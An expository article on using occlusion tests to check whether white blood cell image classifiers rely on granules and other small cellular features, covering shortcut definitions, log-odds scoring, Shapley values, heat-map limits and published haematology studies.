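# Detecting Shortcut Reliance in Medical Image Classifiers by Occluding Small Cellular Features

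## White blood cells, image classifiers and what counts as a shortcut

An occlusion test shows which parts of an image a classifier depends on. The tester hides chosen pixels, runs the classifier on the altered image and measures how much its output changes. Researchers in medical imaging use such tests mainly to catch classifiers that reach the right answer from irrelevant evidence, such as a mark that one hospital leaves on its X-rays, instead of from the lungs. White blood cells suit the method because much of the difference between types is in a few small structures, which a tester can cover while leaving the rest of the cell visible. However, the results are harder to interpret because haematologists, the doctors who specialise in blood, use the same structures, so a classifier that depends on them is not necessarily wrong to do so.

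### The five cell types on a stained smear

A blood smear is a thin film of blood on a glass slide. Laboratories add dyes that bind to some parts of a cell more than to others. The nucleus turns purple and shows the fine pattern of its chromatin, the packed DNA and protein, which can look dense or loose and mesh-like. The cytoplasm, between the nucleus and the edge of the cell, takes a paler colour. In three of the five common types of white blood cell (neutrophils, eosinophils and basophils), it also holds granules, small particles that stain strongly, so these types are called granulocytes. Lymphocytes and monocytes have fewer and much less noticeable granules.

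In *WBCAtt*, Tsutsui, Pang and Wen (2023) worked with pathologists to turn such descriptions into labels a computer can use. The main differences between the types are as follows.

| Cell type | Nucleus outline | Chromatin | Cytoplasm | Granules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophil | several lobes; a curved band in immature cells | mostly dense | pale, sometimes with small holes (vacuoles) | fine, pink |
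| Eosinophil | usually two lobes | mostly dense | pale | round, red |
| Basophil | lobed or irregular | mostly dense | crowded with granules | coarse, purple |
| Lymphocyte | round, filling most of the cell | dense | a thin rim | none prominent |
| Monocyte | indented, kidney-shaped | loose, mesh-like | plentiful, often with vacuoles | none prominent |

Real cells are less tidy than this. OpenStax's anatomy textbook chapter *Leukocytes and Platelets* describes neutrophil granules as light lilac, not pink. According to the scoping review *Artificial inteligence and datasets for leukemia diagnosis*, they are too small to see under a light microscope and only tint the cytoplasm. A neutrophil's "granules" may therefore be only a faint pink texture, while a basophil's are dark blobs that often partly cover the nucleus.

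The successor dataset, which Tsutsui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *WBCAtt+*, describe, covers 10,298 images of healthy cells from one hospital in Barcelona. Each image has values for 11 attributes:

- for the whole cell, its size (big if the diameter is more than twice that of a red blood cell) and its shape;
- for the nucleus, its outline, its chromatin density and the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio (high if above 0.7);
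- for the cytoplasm, its colour, its texture and the presence of vacuoles;
- for the granules, whether prominent ones are present, their colour and their type.

The dataset also outlines the nucleus, the cytoplasm and three other structures pixel by pixel, though not the granules.

Tsutsui and colleagues correlated each attribute value with each cell type, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means the two always occur together. Being a lymphocyte correlates at 0.91 with a high nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio and at 0.80 with a round nucleus. Being a monocyte correlates at 0.73 with an indented nucleus. For all three types of granulocyte, the strongest correlations are with granule type and granule colour.

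These figures should probably be given slightly less weight. The biomedical students who annotated the cells knew each cell's type and could use it, so they were likely to give a doubtful granule the colour expected for that type. Other annotators repeated the work on 1,000 images and agreed with the original labels on the presence of granules 99.9% of the time, but they followed the same procedure, so their agreement does not rule out this bias.

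### How a classifier is trained and scored

An image classifier of the usual kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that turns the pixels of an image into one number $z_c$ for each class $c$. A last step converts these numbers into class scores, which are positive and sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

During training, a program feeds labelled images to the network, computes a penalty (usually $-\log p_c$ for the correct class $c$) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that the labels only name the classes and give the network no information about what defines them. The network can therefore learn to use any pixels that help lower the penalty.

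A classifier's scores can behave like probabilities on familiar images but be far too high on unfamiliar ones. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, fitted simple classifiers on top of 15 pretrained networks, using blood cell images from one dataset. On further images from that dataset, the average gap between the score of the predicted class and the actual rate of correct answers was 0.004. On three other datasets the gap was 0.35, and the scores were too high. An occlusion test measures changes in these scores, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 on an unfamiliar image shows that the output changed but doesn't measure how much the chance of being right changed.

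Studies in this field often measure performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have an excellent AUC even if its scores are much too high.

Macro F1 suits problems with several classes of unequal size. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the cells assigned to that class that really belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of the cells in that class that the classifier finds. F1 combines them, and macro F1 is the plain mean over the $C$ classes:

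$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

*Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (Zamora, Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) shows why the plain mean matters. The test set held 3,294 cells of acute myeloid leukaemia and 130 of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, and most of the classifiers labelled every cell myeloid. Their accuracy was 96.2%, but their F1 was 0.98 for the myeloid class and 0 for the lymphoblastic class, so their macro F1 was only 0.49. WBCBench 2026, a public competition in white blood cell classification, ranked entries by macro F1 (Dai, Ng and Chen, 2026, *A Hierarchical Ensemble Inference Pipeline for Robust White Blood Cell Classification*).

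Tsutsui and colleagues trained a cell type classifier on the Barcelona images, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.997 on cells that were not in its training set. On two sets of external data, meaning images from a hospital, scanner or staining protocol absent from training, it scored 0.564 and 0.742. Sharma and Tapadiva found falls of 34 to 72 percent across their 15 networks. The cause is usually called domain shift, a difference between the training images and the images the classifier is later used on. In the Tsutsui study the differences were large. The Barcelona images came from an automated analyser, while the external set with the lower score came from a smartphone on a microscope and used a different stain. But the fall in macro F1 does not show which cell feature the classifier could no longer rely on.

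### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It treats a trained network as a decision rule. A shortcut is a rule that works on a test set drawn at random from the same source as the training images but fails when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Other rules work only on the training images, and a few, including the intended solution, work on both the same-source test set and under the changed conditions.

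Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example that uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learned these positions, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Their medical example is a pneumonia classifier that could recognise which hospital system had taken an X-ray, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and then predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common the disease was in that hospital. It performed surprisingly poorly at new hospitals.

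Healthy blood cells are like the stars and moons in that several rules fit them equally well. Red granules, round granules and a two-lobed nucleus are each strong clues that a cell is an eosinophil. Tsutsui and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier that received only attributes predicted from the image, and it reached an F1 of 0.994, against 0.995 for a network working directly from pixels. The attributes are therefore sufficient, but we cannot tell from the pixel-based network's F1 whether it uses them, or which ones.

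There is some reason to suspect that classifiers use granules as a shortcut. *WBCAtt+* reports a macro F1 above 0.99 for predicting each of the three granule attributes, but only 0.78 for the outline of the nucleus, so granules may be easier to learn. Experiments in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) suggest that networks learn easy features early in training, and that an irrelevant feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the relevant ones. However, granules are relevant, and annotators disagree more about the nucleus outline, which has six possible values, so this is only a hunch about where to look.

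Whether a classifier that identifies basophils by their granules is taking a shortcut depends on the definition, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal one. Steinmann and colleagues define a shortcut as a model's use of a spurious correlation, which is a correlation between the label and a feature that is not relevant to the task. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, similarly describe factors that predict the label in the training data without being causally related to the task. Under either definition, relying on granules is not a shortcut, however badly the classifier generalizes, because granules are relevant to identifying a basophil. Geirhos and colleagues instead judge a rule by where it fails, so by their definition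 a granule rule that broke down under another laboratory's stain would be a shortcut.

Both accounts describe real phenomena, and giving them different names avoids confusion. *Reliance* is the degree to which a classifier's output depends on a feature, whether or not the feature is medically valid. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions in which the classifier is meant to work. A *fragile feature* is a medically valid feature whose appearance changes with stain, scanner or disease. Haematologists also use granules, so relying on them is not in itself an error, though it may still be a weakness.

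A classifier also doesn't necessarily rely on all the information available to it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a network pretrained on tissue images. A classifier using UNI's internal representation could identify which hospital an image came from with an AUC of 0.948. After Zhang suppressed the hospital information, that AUC fell to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so disease could be classified nearly as well without it.

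### Stable, fragile and spurious: three cellular examples

**A valid and stable feature.** A lymphocyte's high nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio compares two parts of the same cell, so a redder stain or a stronger magnification should leave it nearly unchanged as long as the edge of the nucleus stays visible. (No feature is perfectly stable. The number of lobes in an eosinophil's nucleus, for one, can rise from two to three or four in acute eosinophilic pneumonia, as the review *Nuclear morphologies* records.)

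A stable feature helps only if the classifier uses it in its stable form. On external data, Sharma and Tapadiva found that classifiers built on two versions of DinoBloom, a network pretrained specifically on blood cells, recognised only 16 to 20 percent of lymphocytes and mistook most of the others for neutrophils, whose nuclei look quite different. A classifier built on the general-purpose network DINOv2-B recognised 82 percent, so the images evidently still contained enough information to identify most lymphocytes despite coming from a different laboratory. The attribute predictor in *WBCAtt+* also misjudged cell size on bone marrow images taken at higher magnification. Tsutsui and colleagues suspect that the network had learned size in pixels, whereas a pathologist compares the cell with the red cells around it.

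A classifier that relies on granules is using a medically valid feature, but it can still fail when the granules are missing or look different. Coarse purple granules are the textbook sign of a basophil, but they are soluble in water and may wash out during staining. *Basophil with washed out granules* (Scordino, 2016) includes a photograph of a basophil that has lost its granules this way. Eosinophil granules look red because their proteins react with the dye eosin, so their colour depends on the stain as well as the cell. In certain diseases, the granules themselves are missing.

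Tsutsui and colleagues examined a public dataset for acute promyelocytic leukaemia, a cancer that doctors diagnose partly from immature cells called promyelocytes. They trained a classifier on it that had an AUC of 0.77. The classifier missed 78% of leukaemic promyelocytes with blue cytoplasm, compared with 57% of other leukaemic promyelocytes. The training images contained very few leukaemic promyelocytes with blue cytoplasm. They found no reason in the medical literature why blue cytoplasm should count against the diagnosis, and concluded that the correlation was an accident of the dataset.

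That conclusion is plausible but rests on association. The colour labels came from a predictor trained on healthy cells under a different stain, and Tsutsui and colleagues single out cytoplasm colour as sensitive to staining. The classifier may have responded to the blue colour or to something else that tends to accompany it.

The study of leukaemia subtypes by Zamora and colleagues leaves the same kind of gap. Their training images of lymphoblastic cells all came from one dataset, in which they had replaced the black background with an artificial one, and their images of myeloid cells all came from another. Their classifiers identified at least 99.7% of the lymphoblastic cells on a random split of the pooled images, but only 0% to 2.3% of those from a new source. Zamora and colleagues attribute the drop to the smear background, and its size leaves little doubt that the classifiers had learned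 to recognise the source. But the sources also differed in stain and equipment, and nobody covered the background to see whether the scores would change.

An occlusion test hides a feature to check whether a classifier's output depends on it in a given set of images. Because the test changes the image itself, it can show this dependence in a way that a correlation or a drop in macro F1 cannot. It does not show whether the dependence is safe. Suppose that hiding the granules of a basophil cuts the basophil score from 0.95 to 0.40. The result would look the same in a laboratory whose stain always preserves granules and in one where they regularly wash out, but only the first could use the classifier with some confidence. A similar drop after hiding a patch of blue cytoplasm would indicate an error in both laboratories. Telling these situations apart requires knowledge of the cells and of how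 the next hospital to use the classifier prepares its slides.

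## How an occlusion test is run and scored

Suppose again that hiding a basophil's granules cuts the basophil score from 0.95 to 0.40. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the granules, because the classifier probably wasn't trained on cells with blank patches, and any patch might lower the score. A tester therefore also hides an area of the same size elsewhere in the cell and compares the two drops. The result depends a good deal on how the tester chooses the two areas and which scale they use to measure the drops.

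### The procedure

The tester first runs the classifier on the untouched image $x$ and notes which class gets the highest score. The tester then tracks that class's score for the rest of the test, even if another class later scores higher.

Next comes the *target mask*, the set of pixels that belong to the feature under test. In practice it is a grid $M$ of the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel of the feature and a 0 everywhere else. The altered image is

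$$x' = (1-M)\,x + M\,b$$

where the products are pixel by pixel and $b$ is the *fill*, which supplies the replacement values. Where $M$ is 0 the pixel keeps its original value, and where $M$ is 1 it takes the value of the fill. The fill can be black, a mean colour, a blurred copy of the image or artificially generated tissue, and the choice affects the result.

The tester runs the classifier on $x'$ and subtracts the new score from the old one. The tester then repeats these steps with a *control mask*, which has the same area and a similar position but does not cover the feature. The *occlusion effect* is the drop in score under the target mask minus the drop under the control mask. Several control masks are safer than one, because a single one may cover something else that the classifier uses.

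Good control masks are hard to find in some cells. An eosinophil's cytoplasm may be so full of granules that it has no granule-free area of the right size. The tester then has to put the control patch on the nucleus, where it hides chromatin, or outside the cell, where it probably changes the classifier's output less. A control on the nucleus tends to make the granules look less important than they are, and a control on the background tends to make them look more important.

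The last step is to average the effects within each class so that, as with macro F1, common cells don't dominate the result. The collection described in *Accurate classification of white blood cells by coupling pre-trained ResNet and DenseNet* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) has 22,645 images, including 10,469 of neutrophils and only 224 of basophils. Basophils would make up 1% of an overall average, so even if a classifier depended entirely on granules to recognise them, the effect on that average would be small.

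### Why the scale matters

Class scores are an awkward scale for these subtractions because they can't go above 1. Near that ceiling, a large change inside the network produces only a small change in the score. The usual remedy is to convert each score $p$ to log-odds:

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. With two classes, $L$ is $z_1 - z_2$, the difference between the network's two raw outputs. With more classes, $L$ is $z_c$ minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other $z$ values.

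A fall in score from 0.999 to 0.990 and a fall from 0.600 to 0.591 are both falls of 0.009, but they differ greatly in log-odds. In the first case, the odds in favour of the original class drop from 999:1 to 99:1, a fall of 2.31 in log-odds. In the second, the log-odds fall by only 0.04. A tester who looked only at the scores would treat the two falls as equal and would probably dismiss both.

In log-odds, the occlusion effect for one image is

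$$E = \big[L(p) - L(p_{\text{target}})\big] - \big[L(p) - L(p_{\text{control}})\big] = L(p_{\text{control}}) - L(p_{\text{target}})$$

The score of the untouched image cancels out, but it is still worth reporting because a large fall in score under the control mask suggests that the patches themselves are disrupting the classifier.

Log-odds are hard to compare between networks because they depend on how confident each network is in general. Röhrl, Groll and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Classification of Leukocytes based on Deep Learning*, trained two networks on 11,008 images of unstained white blood cells and found that the larger one was overconfident. They corrected this by temperature scaling, which divides every $z$ by a constant $T$ chosen on separate images. This reduced the larger network's average calibration error by up to 54%. Dividing by $T$ never changes which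 class comes first, but in a two-class classifier with $T = 2$, it halves every fall in log-odds. So an effect of 3 in one classifier and 1.5 in another does not show that the first relies more on granules, unless the tester has calibrated both. Comparing two features in the same classifier is safer, since the same constant applies to both.

It makes sense to report the plain scores as well as the log-odds. When a score falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall by 4.6, which is a large change, but the classifier still gives the cell the same label with hardly any doubt.

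### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A classifier has two classes, eosinophil and neutrophil, and gives an eosinophil the following scores:

| Image | Eosinophil score | Log-odds | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.97 | 3.48 | |
| Granules hidden | 0.41 | −0.36 | 3.84 |
| Equal-area control hidden | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.53 |

The occlusion effect is the fall in log-odds with the granule patch minus the fall with the control patch, or 3.84 − 0.53 = 3.31, with both falls calculated from unrounded log-odds. The odds in favour of eosinophil are 19 to 1 with the control patch and about 0.7 to 1 with the granule patch, which is 27 times lower. The granule patch also changes the label to neutrophil, which now scores 0.59.

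This is strong evidence that the classifier's output on this cell depends on the pixels under the target mask. But one cell is weak evidence about the whole class, so a tester would want to see a similar effect in most eosinophils and a much smaller one in cells without prominent granules.

### Sliding windows and target masks

The best-known occlusion method needs no target mask. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the score of the correct class, and repeated this at other positions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, then plotting the changes in score as a heat map of the whole image. For an image 224 pixels wide, a square 32 pixels wide and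 a step of 8 pixels, this takes 625 runs of the classifier.

Zeiler and Fergus slid a square across photographs to test whether their network recognised objects or only their surroundings. When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the score for "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the most likely label became "tennis ball". A sliding window suits this kind of question because the tester doesn't need to guess in advance which part of the image matters. It could reveal that a classifier depends on a scale bar in the corner of a blood smear image, even if nobody had thought to mask it.

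The occlusion window is too large to isolate a single granule. *Image-based explainable artificial intelligence accurately identifies myelodysplastic neoplasms* (Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports bone marrow scans at 0.204 micrometres per pixel. At that scale, a granule one micrometre across is about 5 pixels wide. A fairly small window of 15 by 15 pixels covers 225 pixels, of which the granule fills about 19. The other 92% hides neighbouring granules, plain cytoplasm and perhaps the edge of the nucleus. If the score falls, the tester can't tell which of the hidden features caused the drop. The heat map also blurs the granule's location, because the window covers at least part of the granule at every position within a span of about 20 pixels.

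Shrinking the window to 5 pixels would cover only one granule, but an eosinophil has many, and hiding one probably wouldn't change the classifier's output. A target mask instead covers all the granules at once and leaves the spaces between them visible.

The 2013 preprint of the same paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, contains an early version of this design. Zeiler and Fergus took five frontal photographs of dogs and masked the left eye, the right eye or the nose in each, with random parts of the dog as controls. They measured how consistently each mask changed the network's internal features across the photographs, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, the eyes scored 0.067 and 0.069 and the nose 0.079, compared with 0.107 for random parts. By the seventh layer, the difference had nearly disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, compared with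 0.073). This tests whether the network represents eyes in the same way across different dogs. It does not show how much the network relied on eyes, because Zeiler and Fergus did not measure the fall in the class score. A granule test needs the same combination of named parts and random controls.

Somebody has to draw the target mask. The pixel-level annotations by Tsutsui and colleagues, for instance, do not include the granules. A tester could hide the whole cytoplasm instead, but this would also remove its colour, vacuoles and texture. Basophils are even harder to mask. *A large dataset of white blood cells containing cell locations and types* reports that an expert outlined the nucleus and cytoplasm of 927 cells of the other four types, but could outline only the whole cell for 218 basophils, because purple granules hid the border of the nucleus. In such cells, a mask over the granules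 also covers part of the nucleus.

Chen and colleagues shrank their images from 1,280 to 224 pixels across before classification, which would reduce a granule 10 pixels wide to less than 2 pixels. A tester should therefore check that the granules are still visible in the image the network receives, and that the mask still lines up with them.

### When one cluster can replace another

A small occlusion effect is harder to interpret than a large one. Take another invented eosinophil, with two clusters of granules, A and B, on opposite sides of the nucleus:

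| Clusters left visible | Eosinophil score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 3.48 |
| A only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| B only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Neither | 0.30 | −0.85 |

Hiding either cluster alone lowers the log-odds by 0.72, little more than the control patch did in the previous example. Hiding both lowers the log-odds by 4.32, three times the sum of the two separate falls. The clusters are redundant, in that either one is nearly enough for the classifier to recognise the cell. A tester who hid only one cluster at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier hardly uses granules.

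If a classifier needs both clusters, hiding either one causes almost as large a drop as hiding both, so adding the two drops together counts the same loss twice.

One joint mask is enough if the tester only wants to know whether the classifier relies on granules as a group. To divide the credit among several features, the standard approach is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages the fall caused by removing a feature over every order in which the features could be removed. In the example, removing cluster A causes a fall of 0.72 if A is removed first and 3.60 if it is removed after B, so its Shapley value is the mean, 2.16. Cluster B has the same value, and the two add up to the joint fall of 4.32.

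For $n$ features, with $v(S)$ as the log-odds when only the features in the set $S$ are visible, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the features. An exact calculation needs $2^n$ versions of the image. That is only 8 for granules, nuclear texture and nuclear outline, but over a million for 20 separate granule clusters. SHAP, a family of methods named after the Shapley value, estimates the values from fewer runs. LIME, which Röhrl and colleagues describe, is a related method that hides random combinations of image patches and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. They note that its results depend strongly on how the software divides the image into patches, so for granules it has the same problem as the sliding window unless the patches follow the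 granules.

Shapley values should not replace the separate and joint falls in a report. A classifier in which each cluster independently added 2.16 would have the same Shapley values as the redundant one above. But if poor staining washed out one cluster, the redundant classifier's score would fall by 0.72 and the other's by 2.16.

Different kinds of feature can also be redundant with each other. An eosinophil may keep a high score with its granules occluded because its two-lobed nucleus is still visible. In that case, the classifier can identify the cell without granules when the nucleus is clear, but it might still depend on them when the nucleus is out of focus.

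### Gradient heat maps

Most studies of blood cell classifiers use gradient heat maps instead of occlusion because they are quick to compute and need no masks. A gradient measures how fast the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains this as a first-order approximation in which the score near the original image is roughly $w^T x$ plus a constant, where $w$ holds the gradients. Removing a granule is a larger change, so the approximation can be badly wrong. In the redundant eosinophil, the score barely changes as long as one cluster remains, so the gradients at both clusters could be small even though the classifier depends on having one of them.

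Grad-CAM, the most popular of these methods in the field, works on the network's internal feature maps instead of on pixels. These are grids $A^k$ that record where in the image the network detects each of many patterns. The method calculates how sensitive the class's raw score is to each grid, averages that sensitivity over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and adds up the weighted grids:

$$\text{map}^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

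The software then stretches the result to the size of the image. The grids usually come from the last convolutional layer and are coarse. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, that layer is 13 by 13 for an image 224 pixels wide, so each position covers about 17 pixels, several times the width of a granule in most images of whole cells. The map also discards negative values, so it leaves out any region that counts against the class.

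Integrated gradients partly address the problem. This method fades the image in from a blank baseline and adds up the gradients along the way, so it can detect a feature whose influence has levelled off by the time the image is complete. The pixel credits sum to the difference in score between the full image and the baseline. But the baseline has to be chosen, much as the fill does, and the half-faded images don't resemble anything a microscope would produce. The total credit inside a granule mask also doesn't generally equal the drop in score when only the granules are removed.

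A strong response inside a network does not necessarily influence its output. When Zeiler and Fergus tested a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. They could see this difference only because they had covered both the text and the wheel.

Tsutsui and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps are a fair example of the method, and they suggest that the network relied on sensible parts of the cell. When it predicted the shape of a nucleus, the map highlighted the thin filament between two lobes, which is what a haematologist would look at. When it predicted the colour of the cytoplasm, the map covered the cytoplasm. But highlighted cytoplasm would look much the same whether the network was responding to its colour, its granules or its vacuoles, and a granule test is meant to separate these.

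Heat maps can also fail to highlight any specific feature. *Deep learning predicts IDH1 mutation status in acute myeloid leukemia* (Eckardt, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to detect a treatable mutation from marrow smears, with an AUC of 0.81. Neither Grad-CAM nor a similar method for transformer networks showed any specific cell feature. The image regions the network weighted most heavily often lacked mature granulocytes, so it may have been responding to the mixture of cells, which a heat map of individual structures does little to reveal.

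Readers need to check how a test was run as well as what it is called. Chen and colleagues report "occlusion testing by the gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) algorithm". Grad-CAM covers no pixels, so this is not an occlusion test in the sense used here, and their maps are weaker evidence than an occlusion test would provide.

### Reasons given in words

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, can be asked directly why they chose a cell type. *Illusion of competence* (Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing 549 blood cells to several models, including GPT-4o. Each model was asked to name the cell and then divide 100 points among 19 features according to how much each had contributed. Even on cells they had identified correctly, the models did not consistently give weight to the presence or type of granules in eosinophils.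 They did give weight to nucleoli (dense bodies inside the nucleus) in platelets, which have no nucleus.

An expert then rated free-text explanations from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on blood cells, from 1 for excellent to 5 for misleading. The average rating was 1.1 for 55 correctly classified cells and 2.8 for 55 misclassified ones. The expert rated 30% of the explanations for misclassified cells poor or misleading. In one case the model mislabelled an eosinophil and described its granules as fine and not eosinophilic. Kukuljan and colleagues conclude that the model's explanations often repeated the textbook description of whatever cell type it had named.

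The excellent ratings for correct answers also fit that explanation. If the model has named the right cell type, a textbook description of that type will usually match the cell, whether or not the model used any of the features it lists. The expert judged whether the description matched the image, but testing whether those features led to the answer requires an intervention, such as hiding the granules. If the model still answers "eosinophil" and cites bright red granules when they are hidden, the reason it gives is false.

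All the general-purpose models in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may well describe cells better. *HemBLIP* (van Logtestijn and Manescu, 2026) trained a model on about 14,000 healthy and leukaemic cells with captions derived from expert annotations, and it described cell structure more accurately than the medical model MedGemma. However, that comparison also measured whether the descriptions fit the cells. No published study appears to have tested whether the reasons newer models generate for naming a blood cell match the features that change their answers.

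### Occlusion studies of blood cells

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have hidden only the granules of white blood cells and reported the loss for each class. Studies that covered parts of blood or marrow images did so to find important regions, rather than to test a feature named in advance.

*Comparative Analysis of ConvNeXt and EfficientNet-B0 for Early Leukemia Detection* (Maharani and Wijayakusuma, 2026) comes closest to the procedure above because it used controls. Maharani and Wijayakusuma trained two networks to tell five types of blood cell apart, used Grad-CAM to find the most important region of a cell, covered it with a black patch and compared the effect with that of a random patch of equal size. They report results for two images per network. EfficientNet-B0's score fell from 0.940 to 0.885 on the first image and from 0.899 to 0.855 on the second, while the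 random patches lowered it by 0.003 and 0.007. ConvNeXt's score fell by only 0.005 (from 0.952 to 0.947) and 0.001, and the random patches made no measurable difference.

Maharani and Wijayakusuma emphasise the ratios for EfficientNet-B0, 18.3 and 6.3, as confirmation that the highlighted regions matter. The ratios are large mainly because the random patches caused only tiny falls. In log-odds, the net effects for EfficientNet-B0 are about 0.66 and 0.34, far below the 3.31 of the invented eosinophil, and the original class stayed well ahead in every image. A random patch may also land on empty background, where almost any classifier would ignore it. The experiment is reasonable evidence that Grad-CAM found regions with some influence on EfficientNet-B0's output. It can't show which feature was responsible, because the patches followed the heat map rather than the outline of a structure.

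The study attributes ConvNeXt's small falls in score to redundancy, with the diagnostic information spread over several regions. The larger fall is only 0.10 even in log-odds, so the falls don't look small merely because the scores were close to 1. Redundancy could be the reason, but the patch may instead have missed what ConvNeXt was using. Covering several regions together would help to decide between these explanations, but the study covered only one at a time.

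The best-known occlusion study in the field concerns acute myeloid leukaemia. In about a third of adults with the disease, the cancer cells have a mutation in the gene *NPM1*, which doctors normally detect with a genetic test. Eckardt, Middeke and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning detects acute myeloid leukemia and predicts NPM1 mutation status*, trained a network to predict the mutation from photographs of stained bone marrow. They had samples from 1,251 patients, 386 of whom had the mutation. The network reached an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 86%.

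To see what the network used, they blocked parts of the image in turn and made heat maps of the effect. Reading the maps by eye, they associated predictions of the mutation with condensed chromatin and pale zones around the nucleus, and predictions of no mutation with prominent nucleoli. A few samples with the mutation also had prominent nucleoli, and the network tended to misclassify these. The link is biologically plausible because the normal NPM1 protein is part of the structure of the nucleolus and the mutated form moves out into the cytoplasm.

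The errors on samples with prominent nucleoli are useful supporting evidence, since one would expect them if the network used nucleoli as a sign of no mutation. Still, the maps only located the sensitive areas, and the researchers named the features. A patch over a nucleolus also hides the chromatin around it. Eckardt and colleagues did not mask nucleoli, chromatin and pale zones separately or report how far the score fell for each, so the study identifies good candidates for a targeted test but does not run one. Redundancy between cells is also a problem, because the photographs captured a median of 168 cells per patient and hiding one cell's nucleoli leaves those of many others in view.

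Eckardt, Schmittmann and colleagues, who built a classifier for acute promyelocytic leukaemia (2022, *Deep learning identifies Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia in bone marrow smears*), later applied occlusion maps to myelodysplastic neoplasms, a group of cancers in which the marrow makes defective blood cells. One recognised sign of these cancers is hypogranulation, in which granulocytes have too few granules. For the 2025 study, they trained networks on marrow images from 463 patients with these cancers, 1,301 with acute myeloid leukaemia and 236 healthy donors. At least three haematologists examined the maps for each image. The networks responded mostly to nuclei, including some that looked normal to the haematologists, and "disregarded" hypogranulation.

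This is the closest published finding about granules, but it is weaker than it sounds. Eckardt and colleagues suggest that the networks may have been confident enough without using every sign, or that some signs were too rare in the training images to learn. They also mention that scores for correct classifications were often close to 1.0. Real changes are hardest to see there unless the tester converts the scores to log-odds. For their maps, they rescaled importance to a 0–1 range and highlighted only values above 0.5, so a region with a real but weaker effect would have stayed unmarked.

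Hypogranulation is also difficult to test by occlusion because it is a lack of granules. Covering a patch of pale cytoplasm removes no granules, and the network may treat the covered patch as another area without any. An occlusion map could therefore stay blank over these cells even if the network did use missing granules as a sign of disease. A better test would paint normal granules into the pale cells and measure whether the score for myelodysplastic neoplasm falls.

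## How to hide a small feature without adding a new cue

To hide the granules of a blood cell, a tester needs a mask that covers them and little else, and a fill that removes them without adding a new cue. Both are difficult because the granules are only a few pixels wide and are scattered through the cytoplasm, often against the nucleus.

### Outlining the granules

The best starting point is probably the set of masks that Tsutsui and colleagues made for their 10,298 Barcelona cells. Two research scientists outlined the first 2,000 images with an interactive segmentation tool. The team then trained a network on these outlines, ran it on the remaining images and had annotators with a biomedical background correct the results. The masks mark the nucleus, cytoplasm, vacuoles, platelets and red blood cells. They don't mark granules, so a tester has to find these inside the cytoplasm mask and,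 in basophils, also on top of the nucleus.

Two standard image-processing methods can find most of the granules to hide. A colour threshold keeps pixels that are redder or more purple than the surrounding cytoplasm, which suits the red granules of eosinophils. Spot detection selects by size instead. It blurs one copy of the image slightly and another more strongly, then subtracts one from the other. This mostly removes anything much smaller or larger than a granule and leaves round spots of about the right size. It can pick out basophil granules over the nucleus, where colour helps little because both are purple, but it will also pick out dense clumps of chromatin.

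Neutrophils are the hardest case. If a person can't point to separate granules, software can't outline them reliably either, so the tester has to treat the texture of the whole cytoplasm as the feature under test and say so in the report.

Someone should correct the masks by hand without seeing the classifier's scores. The attribute labels provide another easy check. Masks for monocytes and lymphocytes labelled as having no prominent granules should be almost empty. If they aren't, the detector is picking up something other than prominent granules.

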